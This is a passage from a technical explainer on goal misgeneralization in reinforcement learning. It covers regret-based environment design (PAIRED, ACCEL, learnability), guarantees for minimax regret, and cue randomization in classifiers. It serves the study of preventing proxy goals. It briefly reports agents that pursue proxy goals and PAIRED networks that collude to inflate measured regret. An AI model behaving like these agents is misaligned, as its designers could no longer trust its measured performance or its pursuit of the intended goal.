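| Solvable but usually failed: the goal is in a side branch, which the agent enters one time in ten | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A search for the lowest return picks the unsolvable maze, from which we can learn nothing about the agent, while a search for the highest regret picks the side branch.

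*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network rewarded for lowering an agent's score built mazes with unreachable goals. The paper calls the general problem of generating environments automatically unsupervised environment design (UED). In UED, the designer leaves some factors of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls, and an algorithm repeatedly chooses their values to suit the agent's current abilities. Domain randomization is the special case in which the algorithm ignores the agent and chooses at random.

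### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues replace it with the return of a second agent. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, the antagonist is its rival, and the adversary builds the levels. Each round has four steps:

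1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then one block at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

If the maze is unsolvable, both agents score 0 and the adversary gets no reward. When agents score higher for solving a maze quickly, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. As the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones to keep getting reward.

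Dennis and colleagues tested the trained protagonists on two difficult mazes designed by a person. The protagonists solved the first maze in 40 per cent of trials and the second in 18 per cent. Agents trained against a score-lowering adversary solved them in 10 and 0 per cent of trials, respectively, and agents trained with domain randomization solved neither. Each figure comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five seeds.

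The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If both agents run past a moved coin, they score the same, so the estimated regret is zero even though the true regret is high. Both agents train on the same levels, so they could easily learn the same proxy.

PAIRED can also go wrong when the antagonist outperforms the protagonist for uninteresting reasons. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, tested PAIRED on a car-racing game. The adversary exploited small differences between the two drivers and eventually produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. The protagonist then drove badly even on simple tracks.

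### Robust prioritized level replay: random levels, carefully kept

Jiang and colleagues got better results without a network that builds levels. Their method, robust prioritized level replay, generates levels at random and keeps a store of those with the highest estimated regret. Before each episode, a random draw decides between two kinds of step:

- In a scoring step, the algorithm generates a new level and the agent plays it without learning from it. The level enters the store if its estimated regret is high enough.
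- In a replay step, the algorithm takes a level from the store, the agent plays it and learns from it, and the algorithm updates the estimate.

Since the agent keeps changing, old estimates become unreliable. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the rule for choosing which stored level to replay. The probability of choosing level $i$ is

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{h(S_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j h(S_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}.$$

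The first part favours levels with high estimated regret $S_i$, where $h$ turns the estimates into weights and $\beta$ sets how sharply the rule favours the top ones. The second part favours levels the agent has not played for a long time, where $c$ is the current episode and $C_i$ is the episode of the last estimate. The number $\rho$ sets the balance between the two parts.

An earlier version of the method also trained the agent on the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues dropped this step in the robust version because training on random levels favours policies that do well in ordinary levels at the expense of the hardest ones. In the car-racing game, the robust version drove significantly better than the earlier one on 20 tracks copied from Formula One, although it learned from only half of its episodes. In the mazes, both versions outperformed PAIRED well before 250 million training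 steps, even when PAIRED had trained for 3 billion.

### ACCEL: editing the levels that worked

Random generation becomes inefficient as the number of possible levels grows, because most random levels are too easy, too hard or impossible. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) adds an editing step. Its method, Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), can start from levels as simple as an empty room. After the agent trains on a stored level, the algorithm makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal. The agent then plays the edited level without learning from it, and the algorithm stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough.

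This works best if levels that differ by a small edit have similar regret. That isn't always true in a maze, because a single block can close the only path to the goal and reduce the regret to zero. Even so, the method's agents solved 53 per cent of large mazes of 51×51 squares, compared with 25 per cent for robust prioritized level replay. In a walking task with eight adjustable terrain factors, they reached about 75 per cent of the best possible score, almost three times the result for replay alone.

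### Estimating regret from the agent's own record

The replay and editing methods have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own experience. Jiang and colleagues describe two estimates. The first, positive value loss, measures how much better an episode went than the critic predicted:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\; 0\Big).$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the difference between outcome and prediction at step $k$, as defined earlier for the CoinRun critic, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. The second estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, compares the critic's predictions with the highest return $R_{\max}$ that the agent has ever achieved in that level:

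$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - \hat{V}(o_t)\big).$$

Both formulas rely on the critic, which can follow its own proxy. The CoinRun critic predicted a high reward near the end of the level whether or not a coin was in view. If the coin has moved and the agent has never touched it, $R_{\max}$ is 0 while the predictions are high, so the second estimate is negative and the algorithm discards the level. If the agent touches the coin once by luck, $R_{\max}$ rises, but the estimate may stay low because the critic already predicted a high reward.

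Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the agent's current average return instead of the critic's prediction. This still requires the agent to have succeeded in the level at least once. In their version of Keys and Chests, the agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance when chests are scarce. With this estimate, the search selected distinguishing levels no more often than random sampling did. It selected them more often than random sampling when the researchers used a separate program to calculate the best possible return for each maze.

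### Training on levels that the agent sometimes solves

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested which levels the two critic-based estimates of regret select. The test used 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly across agent success rates from 0% to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, although true regret should fall as success rises. Positive value loss was so noisy that it often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. The agent therefore spent much of its training on levels where it had little left to learn.

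They proposed a different target called learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p(1-p).$$

The product $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a level, is 0 if the agent always or never solves the level and peaks at 0.25 if it succeeds half the time. One can read $p$ as the chance of a success to learn from and $1-p$ as how much the success rate can still improve.

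The Sampling For Learnability algorithm chooses levels without a critic. By default, it draws 5,000 random levels, runs the agent on all of them, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains for 50 rounds on an equal mix of these and new random levels before the algorithm draws another 5,000.

With an accurate critic, positive value loss would also be close to $p(1-p)$. Ignoring discounts, a correct prediction at the start of an episode is $p$. A success exceeds that prediction by $1-p$ and happens with probability $p$, and a failure adds nothing, so the average is $p(1-p)$. This supports the suspicion of Rutherford and colleagues that the critic's poor predictions are the underlying problem.

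The next table compares the scores for the three mazes above and for a fourth, which the agent never solves even though it is solvable. These scores apply if the antagonist solves the second and third mazes at least once.

| Score | Unsolvable | Mastered | Solved one time in ten | Solvable, never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Antagonist's best return minus agent's average | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 if the antagonist ever solves it, otherwise 0 |
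| Agent's highest return minus its current average | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The last column matters most to someone looking for proxies. An agent that always runs past the coin never solves the level, so learnability gives that level the same score as an impossible one. This is sensible for choosing training levels, since an agent learns little from constant failure, but a tester who used it to search for proxies would miss the clearest cases.

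To compare training methods, Rutherford and colleagues also searched for levels where the finished agents fail. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each agent ten times on every level, and picked out the levels with the lowest success rates. They then ran the agent again on those levels and reported only the new results, because an agent can do poorly in ten attempts at a level through bad luck alone.

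In the single-robot task, all the methods had similar average success over the 10,000 levels, but agents trained for learnability did better on their worst levels than agents from all but one of the other methods did on theirs. The method that matched them used true regret and trained only on solvable levels. When the researchers included unsolvable levels in its training, it performed poorly because its score, $1-p$, ranked those levels highest.

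This definition of learnability applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure. For tasks with graded rewards, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns instead. Their algorithm also has to run many extra episodes, which is practical only with a fast simulator.

### Search methods since 2025

Newer work has kept looking for better scores. *TRACED* (2025) expands the regret estimate to include the agent's error in predicting what happens next, and also uses a measure of how much training on one level helps with others. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, return to a network that builds levels, but give it more frequent feedback so that it can learn which of its choices make a level hard. They also introduce a regret estimate that better identifies challenging levels. The combination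 consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses its levels by learnability, citing the weakness of the older estimates.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends the search to pairs of a task and a level, such as a sequence of goals and the rooms where the agent must reach them. Random pairs are rarely solvable, so telling impossible pairs from hard ones becomes even more important. The paper's method, ATLAS, favours solvable pairs near the limit of the agent's ability and consistently beat random sampling.

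### From a failing level to a factor

All these searches find levels on which the agent does badly, but they don't identify the factor that the agent tracks or show whether it has a wrong goal or a broken skill. If an agent fails a CoinRun level with the coin in an unusual place, the cause could be the coin's position or the level's pits, enemies or walls.

A tester can start looking for the common factor by simplifying the level. Kohli and colleagues report that the navigation agents kept failing in the same mazes after the researchers had removed many of the walls, so those walls were not the cause. If the agent starts to succeed after a particular change, whatever was changed is a possible cause.

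The tester can also compare many failing levels with ordinary ones. Suppose that a search returns 200 failing levels, and the coin is far from the end in 150 of them, or 75 per cent. If the generator puts the coin there in only 15 per cent of all levels, the coin's position is a strong candidate for the cause of the failures. If the generator also puts it there 75 per cent of the time, the failing levels don't differ from ordinary ones in this respect. Parker-Holder and colleagues plotted all eight terrain factors for the high-regret levels that their walking agents could solve. A tester could make the same plot for failed levels and for ordinary ones.

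Many levels found by an editing search may be edited copies of one parent, so they can share features regardless of what the agent responds to. Sampling new levels with and without a suspected feature helps test whether the agent responds to it.

Two maps of the cheese-seeking agents show how the choice of levels affects this step. In a forum comment, monte m plotted how often an agent found the cheese in 10,000 random mazes against the cheese's distance from the top-right corner, measured across and down. The plot showed a clear relationship, but only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner, so distance and maze size varied together. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the starting point the same and moved the cheese to 122 different positions, so differences between positions in their map can't come from the wall layout.

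Once a factor looks suspicious, the tester can run an ordinary perturbation test on it and repeat the test with other seeds. The agent should stay fixed throughout, because some of the levels stored during training defeated an earlier version of it.

### Levels that the search cannot reach

A search can only find levels that its generator or editor can produce. If a CoinRun generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, replay will never find a level with the coin elsewhere, however well it estimates regret. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends completely on the levels its generator proposes, and that someone still has to choose which factors the generator may vary. The search only saves the tester from guessing which combination of values for those factors will cause failures.

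None of the edits that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in their main experiments changed whether a maze was a distinguishing level, so ACCEL could only make more distinguishing levels from those the generator had supplied. When they allowed edits that could separate the goal from the proxy, ACCEL no longer needed the generator to supply any.

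## Does training on high-regret environments prevent wrong goals?

Training on high-regret environments can prevent wrong goals if the search finds the levels where a proxy differs from the intended goal and identifies their regret as high. An agent that pursues the proxy loses reward in those levels, so an algorithm that selects for high regret should collect them. Training on them then discourages the agent from pursuing the proxy, even if nobody knows what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalised this idea in two theorems in 2025 and tested it in three kinds of maze.

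### Rare in training, common in use

A level is non-distinguishing, as defined earlier, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. For the opposite case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a number $C \geq 0$ for what the proxy costs. A level $\theta$ is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy $\tilde{R}$ has regret above $C$ under the intended goal $R$:

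$$\exists\,\tilde{\pi} \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \quad\text{such that}\quad \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\tilde{\pi};\theta) > C.$$

If $C = 0$, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger $C$, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy goal there loses some reward, but too little for the level to count as distinguishing.

The definition requires only one policy that does as well as possible on the proxy but poorly on the true goal. If the proxy is "go to the corner" and walls cut the corner off from the rest of the maze, all policies are equally good at the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though an agent that wanted the corner might still pick up the cheese in that level.

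Goal misgeneralization becomes a risk when distinguishing levels are rare in training and common in deployment. If they make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels, the worrying case is when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

### Average return and worst-case regret

The theorems compare two training objectives. The standard one is to maximize average return over a fixed distribution of levels. The other, minimax expected regret, is to minimize the regret on the worst distribution that an adversary could choose, where the adversary is any procedure that picks levels to raise the agent's regret. Real training only gets close to the best possible result, so both objectives come with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With $\Lambda$ for a distribution of levels and $G^R$ for regret under the intended goal, a policy $\pi$ is good enough if

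$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon \qquad \text{(average return)},$$

$$\max_{\Lambda} G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda) \leq \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda} G^{R}(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{(worst-case regret)}.$$

The first theorem is the earlier result that, when returns are between 0 and 1 and $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy can be good enough by the first standard. In deployment, such a policy can fall more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible return. Under the second theorem, every policy that is good enough by the second standard has an average return in deployment within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

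The table shows the average loss of an agent that always pursues the proxy, with $\alpha = 1$ per cent, $\varepsilon = 2$ per cent, and a loss of 0.9 in each distinguishing level. For deployment, we assume that 95 per cent of levels are distinguishing.

| Who chooses the levels | Share of distinguishing levels | Average loss | Within the tolerance of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training distribution | 1% | 0.009 | Yes |
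| Deployment | 95% | 0.855 | No |
| Adversary | 100% | 0.9 | No |

Standard training may stop at this agent because its average loss of 0.009 is too small to matter. An adversary can raise the loss to 0.9 by choosing only distinguishing levels, so training against the adversary has to continue.

Under the standard objective, more precise training helps only partly. A tolerance of 0.5 per cent would rule out this agent, which loses 0.009 on average. It would still allow an agent that pursues the proxy in half of the distinguishing levels and loses 0.0045 on average.

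The second theorem holds because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution, including the deployment distribution.

This means the theorem almost restates its premise, since an agent with low regret everywhere has low regret in deployment. Training such an agent is the hard part. A worst-case loss of 0.02 is much harder to reach than an average loss of 0.02, although the theorems use the same symbol for both.

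Real adversaries are imperfect too. If the regret on the adversary's levels is always within $\eta$ of the highest available, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \eta$. In the example, an adversary that never finds a distinguishing level falls short of the highest regret by 0.9, so the guarantee weakens to 0.92, which is too weak to rule out the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every possible distribution must have worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$. Other training methods might produce a policy with regret this low, but any method that protects against every shift within the space of levels must produce one.

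### Three mazes with known proxies

The experiments used mazes of 13×13 squares, modelled on the earlier ones with cheese and keys. Each square had roughly a one in four chance of being a wall. The agent saw the whole maze as grids of zeros and ones instead of a coloured picture.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
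| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The labels in the last two columns are approximate. For example, some mazes with the cheese away from the corner are unsolvable, so they can't penalize anything. In Keys and Chests, a short detour for a second key can be the best play even under the intended goal, so the two kinds of level differ in degree.

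In Cheese on a Dish, taking either object ended the episode. The researchers represented the dish with six identical grids in the agent's input and the cheese with only one, which made it easier for the agent to learn to follow the dish.

They compared domain randomization with two search methods. Robust prioritized level replay stores high-regret levels, and ACCEL also edits them. They ran each search method with two measures of regret. One was exact, because a separate program worked out the best possible return in each maze. The program needed only the shortest path to the cheese, but for Keys and Chests it compared 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect things. The other measure estimated regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that maze minus its current average. Only the estimate would be available in most real tasks.

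The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. The researchers then tested the agents on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

### How rare the revealing levels could be

Agents trained with domain randomization did poorly in distinguishing levels unless these made up at least about 10 per cent of training levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. Agents trained with smaller shares still did well in ordinary levels and pursued the corner, the dish or the keys, so they had the skills but had learned the wrong goals.

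In Cheese in the Corner, both search methods were robust with either measure of regret when 1 per cent of generated levels were distinguishing, and some combinations stayed robust at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, the generator makes one distinguishing level in 100,000. By a rough calculation from the training settings, it supplied only about 16 during a whole ACCEL run in either cheese maze. ACCEL could produce more by editing copies of these levels, whereas replay could only reuse them.

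The search methods learned from the same number of steps as domain randomization but took about twice as long to run, because they also had to play levels to score them. That extra time doesn't explain their advantage, at least in Cheese on a Dish, where the researchers trained domain randomization for longer. With 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the search methods were within 200 million. These longer runs used three seeds each.

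The thresholds of 1 and 10 per cent depend on the details of the task. With one grid for the dish instead of six, every method, including domain randomization, was somewhat robust even at small shares. Each added grid made agents trained with domain randomization more likely to pursue the proxy, while the search methods did about as well as before. In CoinRun, which has a different proxy and visuals, 2 per cent had been enough.

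The test is harder when the distinguishing levels place the cheese in only part of the maze. In one experiment, the cheese was outside the corner in some training levels, but always within a square region around that corner. Domain randomization did poorly whatever the size of the region, while the search methods sometimes produced agents that found cheese anywhere. But even some agents trained with the search methods missed the cheese in a few places when the researchers moved it around one fixed maze.

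The experiments also confirmed that searching for training levels with the lowest return works badly. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in Cheese in the Corner, about 80 per cent of the stored levels were unsolvable for most training distributions, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary levels from the generator. The resulting agents failed even in ordinary levels, probably because they seldom received any reward to learn from.

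### Why the estimate failed in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. When chests are scarce, the agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck, so the regret estimate stays low. The next table illustrates this with invented returns, where each chest is worth one point before discounting.

| Level | Best possible return | Highest so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
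|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The search keeps the second level, in which hoarding keys loses the agent little reward, and discards the first. ACCEL probably makes the problem worse, because its edits moved walls and objects but never changed the numbers of keys and chests, so edited copies of the second level had the same fault. Under domain randomization, levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one at least kept appearing at their original rate.

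One possible solution is to train a second agent and measure regret against that agent's return, as PAIRED does. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how the networks in PAIRED can collude. The level-building network is supposed to test both agents fairly, but it earns more reward if it helps the second agent succeed. The measured regret can then be high in levels where the first agent has learned nothing wrong.

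*SPADE* (2026) replaces the second agent with a hint. A language model designs a task and writes a few sentences of advice about it. The estimated regret is the agent's average score with this hint minus its average score without it. With the hint, the agent no longer has to succeed by luck. In Keys and Chests, the hint might be that spare keys are worth nothing. A bad hint can mislead the agent and make the estimate negative, which happened with the smaller models.

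The estimate by Mead and colleagues uses the critic's predictions during the episode. If the environment is deterministic and the predictions $V$ are accurate, then

$$\text{regret} \;\geq\; \max_{t}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{k} r_k + \gamma^{t}V(s_t)\Big) - V(s_0),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.2 at the start and 0.8 once the agent has a key, after which the agent wanders off and fails. Ignoring discounts, a better policy could have got to the same point and earned 0.8 from there, so the regret is at least 0.6.

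This worked much better than the older estimates in mazes where a locked door blocked the way to the goal. But the critic can overrate unsolvable levels, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. Like learnability, this score would therefore be zero on levels where the agent always runs past a moved coin, so it wouldn't detect that failure.

*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces regret with a score based on how much training on a level would change the policy's weights. On a set of unfamiliar mazes, its agents scored 0.964 on average over the middle half of results, against 0.808 for the best older method. This score might detect a proxy that the others miss. If the critic predicts a reward at the end wall and none comes, the update makes running right less likely, so the weights change even though the agent never touched the coin. An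 unsolvable level could produce the same prediction error. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Mead and colleagues tested for wrong goals, so it is unclear whether the methods that improved performance in new mazes also prevent wrong goals.

### When training contains no distinguishing levels

ACCEL can work even when the generator produces no distinguishing levels ($\alpha = 0$), if its edits can create them. In the main experiments, the edits could not do this, and the agents learned the proxy. The edits that solved this moved the cheese to a random square or switched whether keys or chests were scarce, and they worked with either measure of regret.

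The edits are partly responsible for this success. Each edited level went through 12 changes, and the last one always moved the cheese or reset the numbers of keys and chests. As a result, most edited cheese mazes were distinguishing before the search measured their regret. A designer who builds such an editor has already decided to vary the cheese's position, which is the decision that step 5 of the test-and-randomize loop requires.

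Two other sets of edits were less favorable to distinguishing levels. In one, the last edit made a level distinguishing only with probability $\alpha$, so an edited copy of a distinguishing level was usually no longer distinguishing. This did worse than edits that kept the level's type the same, and a mixture of the two fell in between.

The second theorem has the same limit as the searches, because it covers only levels that the adversary can choose. If the coin is at the right-hand end in all of those levels, an agent that always runs right can satisfy the guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover levels where the coin is somewhere else.

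If the designer can name the factor, adding a separate requirement for it may be simpler than searching for high-regret environments. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) discuss how a self-driving car that learns by imitating people can improve its average score by predicting routine driving better while getting worse at rare hazards. They propose giving each requirement its own set of situations and its own limit on acceptable loss, then minimizing the chance of breaking a requirement. Once the car meets the limit for routine driving, further improvement there can't make up for collisions.

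In the worked example, the designer could require an average loss of at most 0.02 in levels where the cheese is away from the corner. The agent that pursues the proxy has a loss of 0.9 in those levels, so it fails the requirement no matter how rare they are.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would test the agent on requirements held back from training, to catch what the designer forgot. The test could compare the agent's average squared excess over the limit on new requirements with its average on the training ones. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 newly drawn requirements to estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The new requirements would also have to come from the same source as the training ones, so a factor that nobody thinks of would be missing from both.

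### Rewards in unusual levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. Designers are least likely to have checked these levels, because they are rare or absent in ordinary training.

A regret-seeking search could amplify the effect of an error in the reward. Suppose a programming mistake gives the agent a point for reaching the empty dish, and nothing for reaching the cheese, whenever the two are apart. An agent that correctly goes to the cheese would then have high measured regret in those levels. The search would collect them, and training on them would teach the agent to prefer the dish. With domain randomization, the mistake would affect only the small share of training levels where the dish and the cheese are apart.

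Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels and still encourage safe behaviour there. They did not test such a method.

### When the agent can't see the whole level

The second theorem, as stated, also assumes that the policy observes the whole level. That was true of the three mazes but not of CoinRun, where each image shows only part of the level.

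Suppose two mazes look identical, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. Opening a door ends the episode. The best an agent can do is choose at random, so its regret is 0.5 in both mazes and no training can reduce it. If there are also mazes where the cheese is in plain view, an agent could run to the corner in half of its attempts at those mazes, losing 0.45 on average, and its worst-case regret would still be 0.5. By the minimax standard, this agent is as good as one that always goes to the visible cheese.

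Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases. The agent may fall short in deployment by at most $\varepsilon$ plus the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst levels and in deployment. In the example, that difference is 0.5 if every deployment maze has its cheese in view.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues had already found the practical version of this problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Once an agent's regret can't fall any further in the levels where it is highest, the adversary keeps choosing those levels and learning stalls, even though the agent could still improve in others. Their refined objective also requires the agent to perform well in the remaining levels, and agents trained on it kept learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect that a similar refinement would restore the guarantee.

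### A guarantee about return

The second theorem limits how much return an agent can lose, but whether a small loss is safe depends on the scale of the returns. If returns run from −1,000 for a disaster to 10 for perfect play, a tolerance of 2 per cent of the range is about 20 points, twice the return for perfect play.

High regret doesn't necessarily mean harm either, as the earlier comparison with a level that has no agent showed. To measure how bad an outcome is, Marklund and colleagues add a second point of comparison, the value of a world unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no agent, but the result is still far better than such a world.

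The theorem also does not establish why an agent gets its return. Two agents can go to the cheese in every maze the adversary can choose, one because it follows cheese and the other because it follows something that always accompanies cheese in those mazes. Both have zero regret, so the adversary cannot distinguish them by regret.

A likely case comes from the earlier experiments with 24 objects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). The agents kept a preference for blue objects and diamonds after a second stage of training on a cross. Each maze in that stage held only the cross, so the old preference did not reduce their reward. These agents did not train against an adversary, but one that could only rearrange the walls could not have penalized the preference. It would have needed to put a blue object in the maze along with the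 cross.

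## Does repeated testing and randomizing converge?

The test-and-randomize loop must end if the designer has a finite list of every goal the agent might learn and each round permanently removes at least one wrong goal. In practice, the list is incomplete and retraining can produce a new proxy goal, so a round without failures may only mean that the tests missed a wrong goal.

Convergence could mean that the agent no longer fails when the tester changes any factor on the list, that it fails in no level the generator can produce, or that it pursues the intended goal even in levels the generator can't produce. A tester can check the first directly and look for evidence of the second by searching or sampling levels. Neither establishes the third, because the intended goal and a proxy may coincide in every level the generator can produce.

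### The elimination argument

Suppose the goal in training is always a yellow line in the corner of a maze with a black background. For each of four factors (colour, shape, position and background), the agent may require the familiar value or accept any value, which makes $2^4 = 16$ candidate goals. Changing only the colour separates the eight candidates that require yellow from the eight that don't, so four tests, one for each factor, leave a single candidate. Three tests can't guarantee this, because with two outcomes each they have only eight possible patterns of results.

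Other tests are slower. Suppose the cheese always lies in a pile with 15 other objects, and the agent might be after any one of the 16. If the tester removes the other objects one at a time and the agent keeps going to the pile, each test rules out one candidate, so it takes 15 tests to leave only the cheese.

The same count applies to training. Once a factor varies, a proxy that depends on it no longer earns full reward. If each round permanently removes at least one proxy, then with one intended goal and fifteen proxies, the loop ends after at most fifteen rounds.

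Experiments described earlier cast doubt on each premise. The list of candidates may be too short, as it was for the cheese-seeking agent. An agent with backup cues can pass every test that changes one cue at a time. A proxy can survive randomization if relying on it loses the agent little reward. Retraining can also give the agent a different proxy, even if only the random seed changes.

### When fixing one cue exposes another

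The clearest evidence that a fix can create a new failure comes from image classification. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a set of pictures of city cars and country cars for a classifier to tell apart. In the training pictures, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95 per cent of the time.

The researchers then tried to remove these shortcuts. The table shows the results of one method, which resampled the training pictures to balance the chosen cue. The last three columns give the change from ordinary accuracy, in percentage points, when a cue pointed to the wrong type of car.

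| Cue balanced in training | Ordinary accuracy | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing the background made misleading objects more than three times as harmful, and balancing the object made misleading backgrounds almost four times as harmful. Three other methods had the same effect to varying degrees. Balancing both cues solved the problem but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, probably because few training pictures had unusual combinations.

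However, the last column shows that all four methods, whichever cue they treated, gave higher accuracy than ordinary training when both cues were misleading. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how one kind of error can increase while the worst case improves. In a simple linear model, the classifier adds up the evidence from the car and from each cue, and randomizing a cue in training reduces that cue's weight to zero.

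Suppose the car counts for 1 point and each cue for 2. A cue adds its points if it agrees with the car and subtracts them if it misleads. The classifier is right when the total is above zero.

| Cue randomized | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, right | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, right | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, wrong |
| Object | 1 − 2 = −1, wrong | 1 + 2 = 3, right | 1 − 2 = −1, wrong |
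| Both | 1, right | 1, right | 1, right |

Randomizing the object makes the classifier fail on misleading backgrounds, even though it relies on the background no more than before. The object had been cancelling out the background's influence, which hid the problem. A tester who sees a new failure after retraining should consider that the agent may have depended on the factor behind it all along.

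Alavi proves that in this model, the worst accuracy over all combinations of misleading cues never falls as the designer randomizes more cues. The designer can stop once the car counts for more than all the cues not yet randomized together. If the car counted for 3 points in the example, randomizing either cue would be enough.

Experiments with neural networks mostly agreed. In one, the background and a watermark usually matched the type of bird in a photograph. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on photographs where only the watermark didn't match the bird, but raised worst-case accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent. Randomizing both the background and the watermark raised worst-case accuracy to 98.2 per cent.

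These gains depended on the altered pictures having the right labels. When 5 per cent of them showed the wrong type of bird for their label, the worst accuracy after randomizing only the background fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. For an agent, the equivalent mistake is an altered level that rewards the wrong behaviour. Each round of the loop adds new levels, any of which could contain this kind of mistake.

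The theorem may not apply to agents, because their actions affect what they see next. The simple model also leaves out the possibility that randomizing one cue makes another stand out more. Li and colleagues found that altering the textures of photographs made watermarks more prominent and, by one measure, made a classifier rely on them more.

### How many training environments are enough?

The loop randomizes only factors that someone has identified. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method meant to work without this knowledge. The designer supplies several training environments, which here are datasets where the misleading cues differ in strength. IRM searches for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

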